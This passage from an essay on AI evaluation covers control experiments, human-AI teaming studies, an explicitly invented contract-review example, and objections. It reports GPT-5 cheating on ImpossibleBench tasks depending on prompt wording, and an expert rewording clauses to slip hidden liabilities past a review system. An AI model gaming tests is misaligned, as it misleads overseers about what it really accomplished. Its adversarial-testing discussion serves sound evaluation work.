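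A dispute about infants shows how much work the second principle can involve. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill while a second puppet pushed it up or a third pushed it down. The babies then almost always reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kindness. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, babies preferred the puppet that had pushed it down. The original team replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows had made the climber's goal unclear. A 2024 study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

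The fourth principle matters because correct answers can hide failures too. Mitchell's group gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles that involve working out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another, and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the models. On a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini gave a rule based on the numbers that stood for colours in its input. A score based only on the grids would have overestimated how well the models understood the puzzles.

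But control experiments take time. The infant dispute lasted 17 years, while developers replace language models within months. Evaluators can't investigate every failure this thoroughly, so it makes sense to start with those that would do the most harm.

### Evaluating people and AI together

Researchers who want to evaluate people and AI together have outlined an experiment that could show whether a person working with the system would notice its mistakes, which none of these tests shows. Programmers would work on real problems from open-source projects under four conditions: a person alone, an AI system alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. The researchers would record how many problems each arrangement solved, how long it took, how often people accepted or rejected the system's suggestions, and how often they were right to do so.

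The last measurement is the most relevant to non-human failures because it shows which errors people catch. The experiment would also test people without assistance before and afterwards, to see whether working with the system had improved or weakened their skills.

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, and results vary with their skill and motivation. Some participants are also much better than others at working with AI, so a system could look good or bad because of who happened to take part. Simulated users are cheaper, but they probably show less fatigue and bias than real ones.

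### An invented example: reviewing contracts

Suppose a company is considering a system that reviews contracts, and tests both the system and its own lawyers on 1,000 clauses (all figures here are invented). They must decide whether each clause is a risk to the client, and a panel of senior lawyers has agreed on the right answers. The system gets 95 percent right and the company's lawyers get 92 percent, so an ordinary comparison would favor the system.

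The company first looks at the individual clauses. The system made 50 errors and the lawyers made 80. They were both wrong on 20 clauses, whereas independent errors would overlap on about four. The system alone was wrong on 30 clauses, and the lawyers alone were wrong on 60. Five more lawyers then review the system's 30. On 18 of them, all five are right, so those 18 are probably non-human failures. The system and the original lawyers disagreed on 90 clauses in total, and a senior lawyer who settled all of those correctly would leave only the 20 shared errors.

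The errors also differ in severity. Four of the system's 50 errors would cost $50,000 each and the other 46 would cost $200 each, for a total of $209,200. One of the lawyers' 80 errors would cost $50,000 and the other 79 would cost $200 each, for a total of $65,800. The system made fewer errors, but they would cost about three times as much. However, five severe errors, all on different clauses, are weak evidence that the system is more prone to them. If the system and the lawyers were equally prone to severe errors, the system would still make at least four of the five about 19 percent of the time. The company should test more high-stakes clauses before it relies on this difference.

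To test consistency, the company rewords 200 of the clauses without changing their meaning. The system got 190 of the original versions right, and the lawyers got 184. On the reworded versions, the system changes its verdict on 24 clauses, 20 of which it had right before, and now gets 174 right. The lawyers, who see the new versions months later, change six verdicts, four of which had been right, and get 182 right, eight more than the system.

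Finally, the company asks an expert to play an opposing party who wants to hide a liability. The expert takes 40 dangerous clauses that the system flags and may try up to 50 rewordings of each, seeing the system's verdicts but not its weights. The expert gets four of the 40 clauses past the system with one attempt per clause, and 26 with 50 attempts. Lawyers who read those 26 reworded clauses flag 24.

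| Measure (invented figures) | Lawyers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original clauses | 92% | 95% |
| Cost of errors per clause | $66 | $209 |
| Verdicts that change after rewording | 3% | 12% |
| Accuracy on reworded clauses | 91% | 87% |
| Dangerous clauses missed under attack | 2 of the 26 that got past the system | 26 of 40 |

The system may still suit contracts based on the company's own template, where the wording hardly varies and nobody is trying to deceive it. It shouldn't work alone on contracts the other side wrote.

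The company could also have lawyers check the system's verdicts. Suppose they correct 20 of its 50 errors, including all four severe ones, but wrongly overturn 25 correct verdicts at a cost of $200 each. That leaves 55 errors and an accuracy of 94.5 percent, slightly worse than the system's alone. But those errors cost only $11 per clause, not counting the lawyers' time. Depending on what that time costs, this could easily be the best arrangement, even though its accuracy is only the second-best.

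### Objections

None of the five methods can cover every possible failure. Nobody can list every way to reword a contract, so every search stops at a somewhat arbitrary point, and Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that finding no bugs doesn't mean there are none. Evaluators can still make a limited claim. If a system handles 30,000 randomly chosen clauses from one source without a severe error, its rate of severe errors on clauses from that source is probably below 0.01 percent. Knowing how a system was trained also helps evaluators decide where to look first.

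Developers may also train their systems to pass any test that becomes public. Two experiments suggest that this could raise scores without improving the systems. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey one logical rule. The forecasts became more consistent with that rule but did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate. In a similar experiment with prompts, Fluri and colleagues cut GPT-4's serious violations of the rule about opposites from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but its violations of the rule about paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

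Adversarial search largely avoids the problem of test questions ending up in training data, since every search can produce new inputs. Logical rules help too, because evaluators can generate new questions from an old rule and keep some rules private. Publishing test items is riskier, so *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests delaying publication or giving access only to verified researchers. It also argues that open records help developers remove test questions from training data and help outsiders check whether they did. This safeguard works only if developers cooperate or outsiders can detect when they don't.

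Another objection is that contrived failures may never occur in use. The results of ImpossibleBench depended heavily on the instructions. In one version of the test, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of tasks under a loose prompt and on 1 percent under a strict one. In another, letting it ask for human help reduced the rate from 54 to 9 percent. A single figure from such a test is therefore weak evidence of how a product with different instructions will behave. Evaluators can partly answer the objection by using the same prompts and tools as real users, and by weighting failures by how often their triggers occur. The objection is much weaker where someone profits from a failure, as when the other side in a negotiation could gain by contriving a clause that the system will miss.

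Finally, evaluators and developers may get tired of standards that keep changing. MMLU-Pro was designed as a harder replacement for MMLU, but many of its items are very easy for models released after June 2024. Tests that rank systems will always need replacing as the systems improve. Logical rules last longer, because swapping the players' roles in a chess position should leave the evaluation unchanged however strong the program is. Requirements based on a particular use can also stay fixed. The contract company could decide before testing that it will accept at most two missed clauses in 40 under a 50-attempt attack. None of the methods can stop it from changing that limit after seeing the results, but publishing the limit beforehand would make the change visible.
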